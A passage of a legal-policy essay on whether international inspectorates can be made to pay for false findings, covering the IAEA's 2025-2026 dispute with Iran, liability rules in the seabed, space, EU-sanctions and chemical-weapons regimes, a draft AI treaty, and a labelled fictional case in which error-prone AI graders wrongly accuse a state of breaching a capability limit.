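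Iran rejected the report in writing within days. It denied having any undeclared nuclear sites or activities, and accused the Agency of relying on forged documents from Israel and giving in to Western pressure. It also argued that the Board had closed the matter of Iran's past activities in December 2015, after that year's nuclear deal. Iran had said that it could not find the source of the particles and that saboteurs might have planted them.

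An inspectorate should be careful with documents from a country that wants to bomb the accused state, as the forged papers about Niger and Iraq show. But besides the archive, the Agency had samples that its own inspectors took. Saboteurs would have had to contaminate more than one site in Iran, and Iran produced no evidence that they had. The argument about 2015 is weaker still, because the Board could not have closed questions about samples that nobody had yet taken.

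On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June.

If Iran ever claimed compensation from the Agency for the war, the timing would appear to support its claim, but the causal link would be hard to prove. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said on the first day of the war that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had first planned the attack for April 2025. If his account is right, the attack would have gone ahead even if the Board had voted the other way.

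### The complaint about Grossi and the end of inspections

During the war, Iran's ambassador to the UN, Amir Saeid Iravani, complained to the Secretary-General and the Security Council that Grossi had breached his duty of impartiality. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, threatened legal action against Grossi for failing to condemn the attacks. Iranian officials were particularly angry about a television interview of 17 June in which Grossi said the Agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. They thought he should have said so before the vote, though the report of 31 May had already contained much the same point.

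The complaint that Grossi stayed silent is not quite accurate either. On 13 June he told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and recalled earlier resolutions of the Agency's General Conference against such attacks. He did not condemn Israel by name, but it is hard to find a rule that required him to, and his immunity covers what he says as Director General. The threat does not seem to have led to a court case.

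The consequences for inspections were much more serious. An Iranian law suspending cooperation with the Agency took effect in early July 2025. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. The UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 deal returned later that month, after Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's procedure for restoring them. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over in November, after the Board passed another resolution. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

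Russia and China dispute that the sanctions on Iran were lawfully restored. Even if the sanctions were, they returned through the nuclear deal and not through the Board's finding, so Iran would struggle to get compensation from the Agency for their effects.

### The vote of 9 September 2026

The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council when it made its finding in June 2025. In June 2026 it again did not report Iran, but demanded that Iran let inspectors in and account for its near-weapons-grade uranium (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran. Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

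The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed it, with 13 other governments as co-sponsors. In a joint statement published by the UK government, the four governments argued that Iran had left serious questions unanswered for more than six years before the finding of June 2025, and that the Statute requires the Board to report such a finding. The Board had nevertheless held back on five occasions to give Iran time. In the latest reporting period Iran had allowed no access to any nuclear facility. The four governments also relied on Grossi's position that no state can suspend its safeguards obligations unilaterally, and said that a diplomatic solution remained possible.

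Much of this is persuasive. Everything the finding relied on happened before the first bombing, so neither war can excuse it. The fifteen months between the finding and the referral also gave Iran a generous "reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board, though it was under attack for part of that time.

The argument about the duty to report is more awkward for the majority. If reporting was mandatory, the Board breached its own Statute for fifteen months. If the Board was free to wait, its choice of September 2026 was political, as Iran says. The Board had waited before, letting more than four months pass between its finding on Iran in September 2005 and its report to the Security Council in February 2006.

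Iran's mission in Vienna called the resolution political and complained that the Board had passed it without consensus. The Statute requires only a majority, so the lack of consensus has no legal weight. Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association. That claim is difficult to reconcile with the text of the Statute unless the finding was invalid, and no court or tribunal has held that it was.

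Iran has a better argument about access since the strikes. Its ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". This resembles a plea of force majeure, which is plausible for a collapsed tunnel or for the weeks when aircraft were overhead. A government might also reasonably fear that a new inventory of its uranium would help an attacker choose targets.

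But an obligation is not impossible to perform just because performing it is dangerous or politically painful. Iran could report what it knows about its own nuclear material without inspectors entering a tunnel, but it has not provided updated reports. Before the strikes, it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which by the Agency's yardstick is enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The Agency believes that more than 200 kg of it remains at one site. President Masoud Pezeshkian also said on 24 September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that rubble is not the only obstacle to inspecting the sites.

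The refusal would not qualify as a countermeasure either. Iran would have to prove that the Agency had broken an obligation. It would also have to limit the effect on the Agency's work, which a ban on inspecting the most important sites hardly does.

Iran disputes the June 2025 finding, but nobody has shown it to be false, and the uranium particles remain unexplained. A convincing innocent explanation would not resolve the parts of the finding that concern Iran's failure to cooperate, because those do not depend on where the uranium came from.

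### Since the referral

The Security Council has been too divided to act. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes a General Assembly debate on 1 October, held because Russia and China had vetoed a panel of experts on the Iran sanctions. The Council discussed the referral on 27 October, when Grossi urged Iran to grant access without delay. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) called the referral largely symbolic, given the likely Russian and Chinese vetoes.

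In November the Agency reported that it was "increasingly concerned" about the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let inspectors visit (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

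The two sides repeated their positions when the Board met on 19 November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections of the previous quarter had taken place at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical reason prevented access to the bombed sites. Najafi replied that blaming Iran for the interruption confused cause and effect and punished the victim, Iran's state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

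One disagreement between Iran and the Agency would suit arbitration well. In 2021 Iran stopped applying a rule that requires it to tell the Agency about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. The Agency says that Iran cannot drop the rule without its consent. This is a short question about what an agreement means, and three arbitrators could probably answer it within a year. If Iran asked for arbitration, the Agency would have an awkward choice, because the Board relied on the same rule in its finding and could invoke the exclusion in paragraph 22. But the Agency could make the request itself, and Iran would find a ruling in the Agency's favour harder to dismiss as political than another vote.

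## Treaties and courts under which an organization can be made to pay

No court can order the IAEA to compensate a state for a false finding, because the governments that designed the safeguards system gave no court that power. Treaties on seabed mining and space launches, however, can make international organizations liable for damage, and the EU's courts have ordered it to compensate people and companies it wrongly accused of helping Iran's nuclear programme. Nobody wrote these rules for verification findings, and an accused state would recover only part of its losses under any of them. But they show what terms governments have been willing to accept.

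### Claims against the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, awards contracts to mine the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction and can send inspectors to check that contractors follow its rules.

Suppose the International Seabed Authority's laboratory mixes up two sediment samples, and the Authority issues an emergency order stopping the work of a company that has caused no pollution. Under article 22 of Annex III to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), the Authority is liable for "any damage arising out of wrongful acts" in the exercise of its powers. It must pay for the actual amount of damage, taking into account anything the company did to contribute.

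The company still has to show that the mix-up was wrongful, and article 22 does not define "wrongful". But claimants have more rules to rely on than a state under IAEA safeguards. Article 187 lets a member state sue the Authority for violating its own rules, regulations and procedures, as well as the convention's provisions on the seabed. If the procedures require two labels on every sample, a missing label could be a breach. An inspected state probably could not rely on a rule about gloves in an IAEA manual in the same way.

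Article 22 also makes the Authority liable when its staff leak trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments finished negotiating ten years later, exempts the OPCW from liability for such leaks.

The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg hears these claims, and its judgments are binding. Member states, state enterprises and companies that a member state sponsors can bring them. Unlike the refinery that closed after a false nuclear finding, the mining company could therefore sue in its own name, though its bank could not.

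Like most international organizations, the Authority has immunity from legal process unless it waives it. Claimants therefore generally cannot sue it in national courts, but the convention allows them to sue it in an international court.

Under Article 189, the chamber may not review how the Authority uses its discretion or strike down its regulations, but it can decide whether the Authority misused its powers or broke an obligation, and award damages. If a safeguards agreement had a similar clause, judges could examine how an inspector took a swab. The IAEA would argue that the Board's vote was a matter of discretion, and might well win that argument.

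Other provisions of the convention are meant to prevent the loss. Except for emergency orders, the Authority may not enforce a fine on a contractor, or suspend or terminate its contract, until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to go to court. Under article 185, the Authority may not suspend a member state's rights for gross and persistent violations until the chamber has found that the state committed them. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, can demand urgent action while a dispute is pending. Delay is more dangerous with enriched uranium than with mining, but the exemption for emergencies suggests a compromise. Inspectors could seal suspect material at once, while penalties would not be enforced until a judge had ruled.

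The International Seabed Authority might be unable to pay a large award. Its yearly budget is only around $10 million, and under article 174 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, member states are not liable for its debts. Nobody is known to have won damages from it, so the liability rules are largely untested.

### Ships stopped on a false suspicion

Article 110 of the same convention allows a warship to board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading or a few other offences. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the merchant ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is entitled to compensation for any loss, even if the warship's captain acted carefully and in good faith.

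Article 232 holds governments to a less strict standard. It applies to measures taken against foreign ships over pollution, and makes a state liable if those measures were unlawful or went beyond what was reasonably required "in the light of available information". A port authority that detained a tanker because of a convincing but mistaken laboratory report might owe nothing. But the state must still let the shipowner sue in its courts.

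Article 110 is the existing rule closest to what a wrongly accused state would want. It would still exclude a state that had hidden records or given inspectors contradictory explanations, because that conduct would have justified the suspicion. It would not have helped the owners of the *Yinhe* either, because carrying chemicals is not one of the listed grounds for boarding.

### When an organization's satellite falls

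The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), usually called the Space Liability Convention, imposes liability for damage on the ground even without a wrongful act. For damage to another country's spacecraft in orbit, the claimant has to prove fault.

Under article XXII, these rules also apply to an organization that accepts them, provided that most of its members have joined both this convention and the general treaty on outer space. The European Space Agency has accepted them. The organization and those of its members that are parties to the convention are then jointly and severally liable, so the claimant can demand the whole sum from any one of them. However, the claimant must first present its claim to the organization, and can turn to the members only if the organization has not paid within six months.

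The six-month limit applies to a sum that the two sides have agreed or that someone has determined to be due, so it does not help the claimant while they still dispute the amount. Once the sum is set, for example at €100 million, the claimant could eventually collect all of it from France alone, and France would have to recover the other members' shares from them. Under the general rules, an injured state normally has no claim against members.

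The procedure for enforcing this liability is much weaker than the liability itself. If a year of diplomacy fails, either side can ask for a three-person claims commission, and a government cannot block it by refusing to appoint its member. But the commission's award is binding only if both sides have agreed to that. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

In January 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up. It settled for C$3 million in 1981, without a claims commission.

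The Space Liability Convention covers death, injury, damage to health, and loss of or damage to property. It would not cover lost exports or a ruined reputation, which make up most of the harm from a false finding. Governments could accept strict liability for satellites partly because crashes are rare and it is usually clear what caused the damage and who suffered it. An inspectorate under the same rule would have to pay compensation for every false finding, however careful it had been.

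### What Safa Nicu Sepahan recovered

The EU is an international organization, though with far wider powers than any inspectorate. Its treaties make it liable for damage that its institutions cause, and its own courts hear the claims. The claimant must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, actual damage, and a causal link between them.

In May 2011 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, added Safa Nicu Sepahan to its Iran sanctions list and froze its assets in the EU. The Council accused the Iranian company, which works mainly on electrical power projects, of supplying equipment for the enrichment plant at Fordow. In November 2014 the EU's General Court annulled the listing and ordered the Council to pay €50,000. This was the first time the court had awarded damages for a wrongful sanctions listing, according to Barakatt, writing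 for the American Society of International Law.

*EU court awards damages for 1st time in a sanctions case* (European Sanctions, 2014) explains that the Council was in breach because it had apparently neither checked its facts nor gathered evidence for its accusation. The court also held that annulling the listing did not repair the harm to the company's reputation. The ICJ, by contrast, had given Bosnia only a declaration.

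But the company had claimed €7.66 million plus interest, including €2 million for damage to its reputation. It received about 0.65 per cent of the total and 2.5 per cent of the reputation claim. It recovered nothing for lost business because it could not prove to the court's satisfaction how much it had lost and that the listing was the cause.

Both sides appealed. According to a note by the Council of the European Union (2015), the company complained that the court had rejected its whole claim for financial losses and had set the award for harm to its reputation too low. In its cross-appeal, the Council argued that it should not have to pay at all. In *Safa Nicu Sepahan Co v Council*, decided on 30 May 2017, the EU's Court of Justice rejected both appeals. It found no error in the amount, and confirmed that the Council had a duty to substantiate its measures and had breached that duty seriously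 enough to be liable.

IAEA safeguards agreements contain no express duty of that kind. Under the EU rule, an institution that makes a false accusation without evidence can be liable even if it sincerely believes the accusation.

Later claims show similar limits. In 2019 the General Court awarded €71,000 to Fereydoun Mahmoudian, an Iranian businessman. The EU had listed both him and his electrical supply company, Fulmen, over Iran's nuclear programme. Tehran Bureau's *Fulmen v Council of the European Union* reports that the award was for non-material harm and that the names had stayed on the list for more than three years. Iran's Bank Refah Kargaran got its listing annulled because the Council had given inadequate reasons, but in 2020 the Court of Justice held that this failure did not entitle the bank to damages.

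An accused state might also be able to bring a case in the EU's courts. In 2021 the Court of Justice allowed Venezuela to challenge EU sanctions in its own name, although Venezuela later lost on the merits. If the EU imposed sanctions because of a false IAEA finding, the Council could present the finding as evidence, and the state would have to show that the Council should have doubted it. The EU's courts also could not order the IAEA to pay anything.

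### Charging the state that made the accusation

Under article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The requesting member must provide the information behind its concern and refrain from "unfounded inspection requests". The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an abusive request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

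After the inspection, the Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right. If it finds abuse, it must consider whether that state should bear some of the inspection's cost, but it does not have to charge anything. Any payment would cover only the inspection and would not compensate an innocent chemical plant for orders lost during the inspection and press speculation about nerve gas.

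This discourages false accusations a little without making the inspectorate afraid to report. But no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so the Council has never had to decide what counts as abuse.

### How the four regimes compare

| Regime | Who can claim | Who decides | What must be shown | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed Authority | Member states, state enterprises and sponsored companies | Seabed Disputes Chamber | Wrongful act and actual damage | The Authority |
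| Space Liability Convention | States, also on behalf of their citizens and companies | Claims commission, binding only by agreement | Physical damage (and fault, in orbit) | The organization, then its members |
| EU sanctions listings | Listed people and companies, perhaps states | EU courts | Serious breach, damage and causal link | The EU |
| Challenge inspections | Nobody; the Council reviews every inspection | OPCW Executive Council | Abuse of the right to request | The requesting state |

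The regime with the strictest liability covers the narrowest range of damage. Regimes that allow recovery for economic loss require the claimant to prove a breach. No existing treaty combines the three features that would help an accused state most: the EU's duty to substantiate accusations, a court like the seabed chamber, and members that have to pay if the organization does not.

One reason may be lack of demand, since negotiators do not usually design a court for a kind of claim that hardly anyone has brought. Reinisch's *Second report on the settlement of disputes* (2024) found from governments' and organizations' replies to a questionnaire that their disputes with each other often concern headquarters, privileges and immunities. Mining companies had an obvious interest in the seabed rules, because they would be reluctant to invest if the Authority could stop their work without being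 liable for its mistakes.

### How special rules replace the general ones

Article 64 of the 2011 articles allows for regimes like these by providing that the general rules do not apply "where and to the extent that" special rules of international law govern the same matter. The International Law Commission explained that a special rule may supplement the general ones or replace them, wholly or in part.

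A court would therefore consider each issue separately. If a European Space Agency satellite destroyed a warehouse, the Space Liability Convention would determine whether the agency's members had to pay, overriding the general presumption that they do not. The convention does not cover apologies, so a claimant that could also prove a wrongful act might still ask for one under article 37.

Special rules can also take rights away. The OPCW's exclusion of liability for leaks removes compensation that the general rules might have provided. According to the Commission, an organization's own rules can also take rights away from its members, even implicitly. Those rules would not bind a non-member state, which could still rely on the general rules.

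It can be hard to tell whether an unwritten special rule exists. The European Commission says that when a customs officer in an EU country enforces EU law, the act is legally the EU's. A World Trade Organization panel accepted this in 2005, but the European Court of Human Rights attributes such acts to the country. The International Law Commission described the disagreement without settling it. States that want an inspectorate to answer for false findings should therefore write the rule into its treaty.

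### What a draft AI treaty provides

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has proposed a treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would create an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body to monitor AI chips and test models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the proposed agreement's aim with that of the nuclear non-proliferation treaties.

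Under article XIII, the inspectorate's own officials would evaluate declared AI models, mainly to decide whether limits on training and chips need changing. But the Director-General could share detailed information with governments or the public if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, so a false score could spread quickly. The articles on inspections, disputes, enforcement and evaluations do not require the inspectorate to correct a mistake or compensate anyone for it.

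Article XI sets out a procedure for disputes but provides no court or arbitrator. A state that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and 5 days to explain itself. If that does not resolve the matter, the Executive Council can adjudicate. It can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". A state could perhaps use the procedure to complain about the inspectorate, since it covers concerns about how the agreement is implemented, but every step assumes that the complaint is against a state.

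The drafters modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out the clause on charging a state for abusing them. They need it less because each country would face at most 20 inspections a year and each inspection would require consensus in the Executive Council, whereas a chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

The greater danger to an innocent state comes from article XII, on Protective Actions, which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The drafters cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran among their precedents. A government could take such action on "credible evidence" that a state was developing superintelligence or about to try. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, but the evidence could be credible and still be false. The parties would also agree not to retaliate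 against measured actions, and not to treat actions that meet the article's conditions as aggression.

A state whose data centre was bombed because of a false score might therefore have signed away its best claim, which is against the attacker. As a special rule, Article XII would replace the general rule that a state acts at its own risk. But a court might refuse to apply Article XII to an armed attack, because the UN Charter restricts the use of force and takes priority over other treaties.

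The Executive Council would review each action afterwards. If it found one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it could respond as it would to any other violation, but the listed measures do not include compensation. The Council might be reviewing a strike it had recommended itself.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the same text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the dispute procedure as a way to minimize unnecessary Protective Actions. The deadlines are short because the drafters hope that governments will wait for a ruling before they attack. A duty to pay for mistakes would give governments another reason to wait. A state that truly believed it faced extinction would hardly be put off by the price of a data centre, which should ease any worry that the duty would make governments hesitate when the threat was real.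 A clause like article 110 of the law of the sea convention would let a state act but make it pay if the accused state turned out to be innocent and had done nothing to cause the suspicion.

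## A worked case: an AI evaluation wrongly accuses a state

The following case and its figures are fictional, except for figures with a named source. A treaty bans AI models that can solve more than 250 of 500 set problems in designing dangerous pathogens. An inspectorate's AI agents test a model trained in state A and report that it solved 276. The inspectorate orders A to switch the model off for six weeks during its investigation. The governing body then finds A in breach, and other states impose sanctions. Thirty weeks later, biologists re-mark the answers by hand and find that the model had solved only 200. The AI agent that graded the answers had accepted 120 wrong ones and rejected 44 right ones.

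By then A has lost €100 million. Extra inspections and its own experts cost it €3 million, the shutdown cost €7 million, and the rest is lost trade, at €3 million a week.

### How often this could happen

Suppose the inspectorate evaluates 400 models a year and 2 per cent of them, or 8 models, exceed the limit. A test that detects 90 per cent of breaches will report about 7 of those 8. If the test also gives a false alarm for 3 per cent of the 392 models that comply, it will wrongly report about 12. Only 38 per cent of the accusations are right, although the test's detection rate and false-alarm rate both make it look accurate.

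If *p* is the share of models in breach, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of accusations that are right is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The better states comply with the treaty, the less likely an accusation is to be right. If 10 per cent of models exceeded the limit, 77 per cent of accusations would be right. If only 0.5 per cent did, 13 per cent would be right.

A second check helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If it confirms 95 per cent of the true alarms and 10 per cent of the false ones, about 6.8 true accusations and 1.2 false ones remain a year, so 85 per cent of accusations are correct. The second check also leads to one more missed breach roughly every three years, and the chance of at least one false accusation in any given year is still about two in three.

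The first alarm therefore justifies asking questions but not accusing anyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists responses to ambiguous evidence in order of severity. An inspectorate could ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious site more closely, use more intrusive methods, or demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI computers. The paper reserves the shutdown for extreme cases because of its economic cost. It also suggests partial penalties, to deter a state from hiding one large violation among many ambiguous ones. On the figures above, a penalty after every first alarm would fall on 12 compliant developers and 7 guilty ones.

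### Whether 3 per cent is realistic

Good automated graders have accepted about 3 per cent of wrong answers when grading single answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI model achieved this rate on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, judged against the marks of two people who had the official answers. It also rejected 15 per cent of the right answers. *Grading the Grader* (2026) reports better results on data-analysis tasks whose answer is a single number. The study combined a text-matching program, an AI grader and human checks in layers. Neither automated grader accepted a wrong answer in the sample, and the AI grader accepted 70 of the 72 right ones.

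A plan for making a pathogen has no single right answer. In that respect it is more like a computer program, and graders do much worse on programs. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 1,854 pieces of code that had passed their automatic tests. It classed 26.1 per cent as wrong and could not determine whether another 37.3 per cent was correct.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three AI models grade the work of 35 coding agents on 250 software problems, and compared the grades with the results of code tests, which are sometimes wrong themselves. The median share of failed attempts that a grader accepted was about 66 per cent for two of the models and 40 per cent for the third, GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol's rate ranged from 2 to 69 per cent depending on whose work it was grading. All three graders accepted more failures from the more capable agents, even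 on the same problems. This would be a problem for a treaty that limits capability, because graders would be most likely to accept failures from the models closest to the limit.

Over 500 problems, random grading errors mostly cancel out and would shift a score by only about two percentage points, but errors that always go in the same direction do not. The grader in A's case has GPT-6 Sol's median rates, so it accepted 40 per cent of the 300 wrong answers (120) and about 78 per cent of the 200 right ones (156), for a score of 276. Running the test again would give roughly the same score. At those rates, any model that solved more than about 132 problems would score above 250. False alarms could therefore be nearly certain for strong but lawful models even if the average false-alarm rate is 3 per cent.

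The inspectorate could try to correct the score using the grader's known error rates. With the right rates, the correction gives exactly 200. But if the inspectorate measured the rates on last year's weaker models, where the grader accepted only 20 per cent of wrong answers, the correction gives 303, which is worse than no correction. Similarly, in Li's data, correcting with an older version's rates raised the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that a grader's error rates do not in general carry over from one agent to another, and recommends auditing a random sample of the results in question.

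### Errors that make a model look weaker

Many of the known errors are instead runs wrongly recorded as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 150 recorded failures from five tests of AI agents that operate computers. Two AI models reviewed all 150, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every one on which the models disagreed. The paper concludes that 15.3 per cent of the failures were wrongly recorded. The scoring had rejected good work in 10.7 per cent of the 150, and the task was broken in 4.7 per cent. The error rate ranged from zero in a test that checked database records to 21.7 per cent in two of the others.

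Badly written tasks are a common cause of wrong verdicts. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), three engineers judged 40 of 58 automated verdicts correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, a program was failed because the task description left out something the grader checked for. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, by the AI developer OpenAI, reports worse flaws in a widely used programming test. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently, and 59.4 per cent of those problems had serious flaws.

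Even leading experts can get the answers wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists and asked for numerical answers, so that no AI grader had to interpret a formula. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The organizers first thought it had failed several more, but when they consulted the experts, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions. After the final runs, they also found two questions that did not fully specify the conventions to use. Each agent took the full test only once.

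Under A's treaty, errors of this kind would hide real breaches rather than accuse an innocent state. But another treaty could require models to *pass* a test, for example by refusing dangerous requests. A grader that rejected good answers would then lead to false accusations, and the 15.3 per cent would become the figure to worry about.

The same test can contain both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement test, were broken. Some rejected valid work, while others let incomplete work pass. Human reviewers found the second fault in 9.4 per cent of the tasks, but an AI-assisted review found it in only 4.1 per cent. An inspectorate that used AI to look for faults might therefore miss more than half of those that could lead to a false accusation.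 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test, but getting a governing body to rescind a vote is much harder.

### When both checks share a flaw

The second check raises the share of correct accusations to 85 per cent only if its errors are independent of the first check's. If half of the 12 false alarms come from a flaw that both checks have, the second check confirms all six of those and a tenth of the others, and only 51 per cent of the accusations it confirms are correct. If the shared flaw causes all 12, the second check removes no false alarms and still wrongly rejects a few real breaches.

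AI graders do share flaws. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had leading models from three developers choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. With an error rate of about 8 per cent, when one model was wrong, another was wrong too about 60 per cent of the time. If the inspectorate's second check confirmed 60 per cent of the false alarms, only 49 per cent of its accusations would be right.

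Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of graders, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the actual number and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.56, so the three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders.

Buying the second check from another company may help little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, which is a reason to change supplier. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.42 between developers and 0.40 within the same developer, so changing supplier would have gained almost nothing. A different kind of AI system may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specially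 for making decisions.

When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models with freely available weights to six leading models, the errors became more independent, and the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a majority vote of the three leading models was still right slightly more often than a vote of all eleven (93.3 against 91.5 per cent). Human specialists are probably the best second check for A's answers, provided they do not use the same faulty answer key.

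### What A could recover in five variants

Assume that A's treaty copies the IAEA's main terms. The inspectorate must make independent measurements, keep what it learns confidential and give an accused state a reasonable opportunity to explain. Disputes can go to arbitration, except those over a finding or the measures that follow from it. The inspectorate and its staff are immune from national courts. No clause guarantees accuracy or compensation.

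In every variant, A can also pursue states whose sanctions broke a treaty with it, because they acted at their own risk. If those states account for a third of the lost trade and a court has jurisdiction over them, that claim is worth up to €30 million. A World Trade Organization panel would not be enough, because its rulings require a government to end an unlawful measure but do not normally compensate for past losses.

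The table covers what A could get from everyone else.

| Variant | Breach | Responsible party | Immunity | Forum | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector approved the result | Careless testing, if a reasonable check would have exposed the error | Inspectorate | Inspectorate and inspector | Arbitration over the test and the shutdown | Retraction; up to €10 million if the testing was careless |
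| The system published it automatically | Breach of confidentiality, even if the score was right | Inspectorate | Inspectorate | Arbitration over the alert | Up to €6 million for the two weeks before the vote, plus the €10 million if the testing was careless |
| A member state supplied the system | Careless testing; bad faith by the member if it knew of the fault | Inspectorate, possibly the member | Both, in national courts | Arbitration; the ICJ for the member, if it accepts jurisdiction | Up to €10 million; nothing from the member without proof that it knew |
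| The supplier hid a known defect | Fraud under national law | Supplier | Normally none | National court | Nothing in some countries, a large award in others |
| The inspectorate ignored A's evidence | No real opportunity to explain; lack of good faith | Inspectorate | Inspectorate | None that binds; perhaps an advisory opinion | Retraction and perhaps a negotiated sum |

#### An inspector approved the result

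The inspector's signature makes the report the inspectorate's act, so the dispute is over whether the inspectorate took enough care. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors could observe capability evaluations alongside the main researchers. Observing would not have helped A, because the agents carried out the test as planned, but reading the answers would have. Of the 276 accepted answers, 120 were wrong, so an inspector who read ten at random would have had only about a 3 in 1,000 chance of finding no errors.

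A biologist might need a day to read ten answers. Given what researchers had published by 2026 about automated graders, a tribunal could reasonably decide that measuring with care included reading a sample of that size. But if the inspector did read a sample, and the answers were so plausible that specialists disagreed about them, A would probably have no claim.

A could expect at most €10 million, for the extra inspections, its experts and the shutdown. The inspectorate ordered the shutdown before the vote, so the exclusion for findings should not apply. The inspectorate would reply that the treaty let it act on suspicion, and A would answer that the suspicion came from a careless test. A almost certainly cannot recover the €90 million in lost trade, which followed the vote and other governments' decisions.

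The company that trained the model also suffers losses, but it cannot use an arbitration clause meant for states. The International Law Commission's draft guideline 8 recommends that organizations settle disputes with private parties in good faith, taking account of any "disparity between them". Fife explained that the drafters had in mind private parties that are stronger than the organization as well as weaker ones. A leading AI developer could easily have more money and better lawyers than the inspectorate that tested its model.

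#### The system published the result automatically

In this variant, the system sends the score to every member government two weeks before the vote. Customers start cancelling orders that day, which adds €6 million to A's losses.

Publishing a score is lawful in itself, but the International Law Commission noted that an organization carrying out a lawful activity can be responsible if it breaks a related obligation, such as a duty to take preventive measures. The IAEA's model agreement, for example, forbids the Agency to give states information from inspections, and lets it give specific information only to the Board and to staff who need it. If A's treaty has the same rule, the alert broke it, and would have even if the score had been right.

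With this claim, A does not have to argue over whether software can be an agent, because the duty does not depend on care. A can also take the claim to arbitration, because there was not yet a finding to exclude. But the claim does not cover losses from the day of the vote onward, because the finding is then their main cause. If the treaty had authorized automatic alerts, A would have no claim for the €6 million.

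#### A member state supplied the system

State B supplies the inspectorate's evaluation system but keeps the code secret. Because the inspectorate's staff run the system, its use is the inspectorate's own conduct. State A could argue that a test nobody at the inspectorate can examine is not an independent measurement. The inspectorate would answer that "independent" in the IAEA's agreement mainly means independent of the inspected state's accounts. Both readings are possible, but A's reading would fit an AI treaty better because B may have AI companies that compete with A's.

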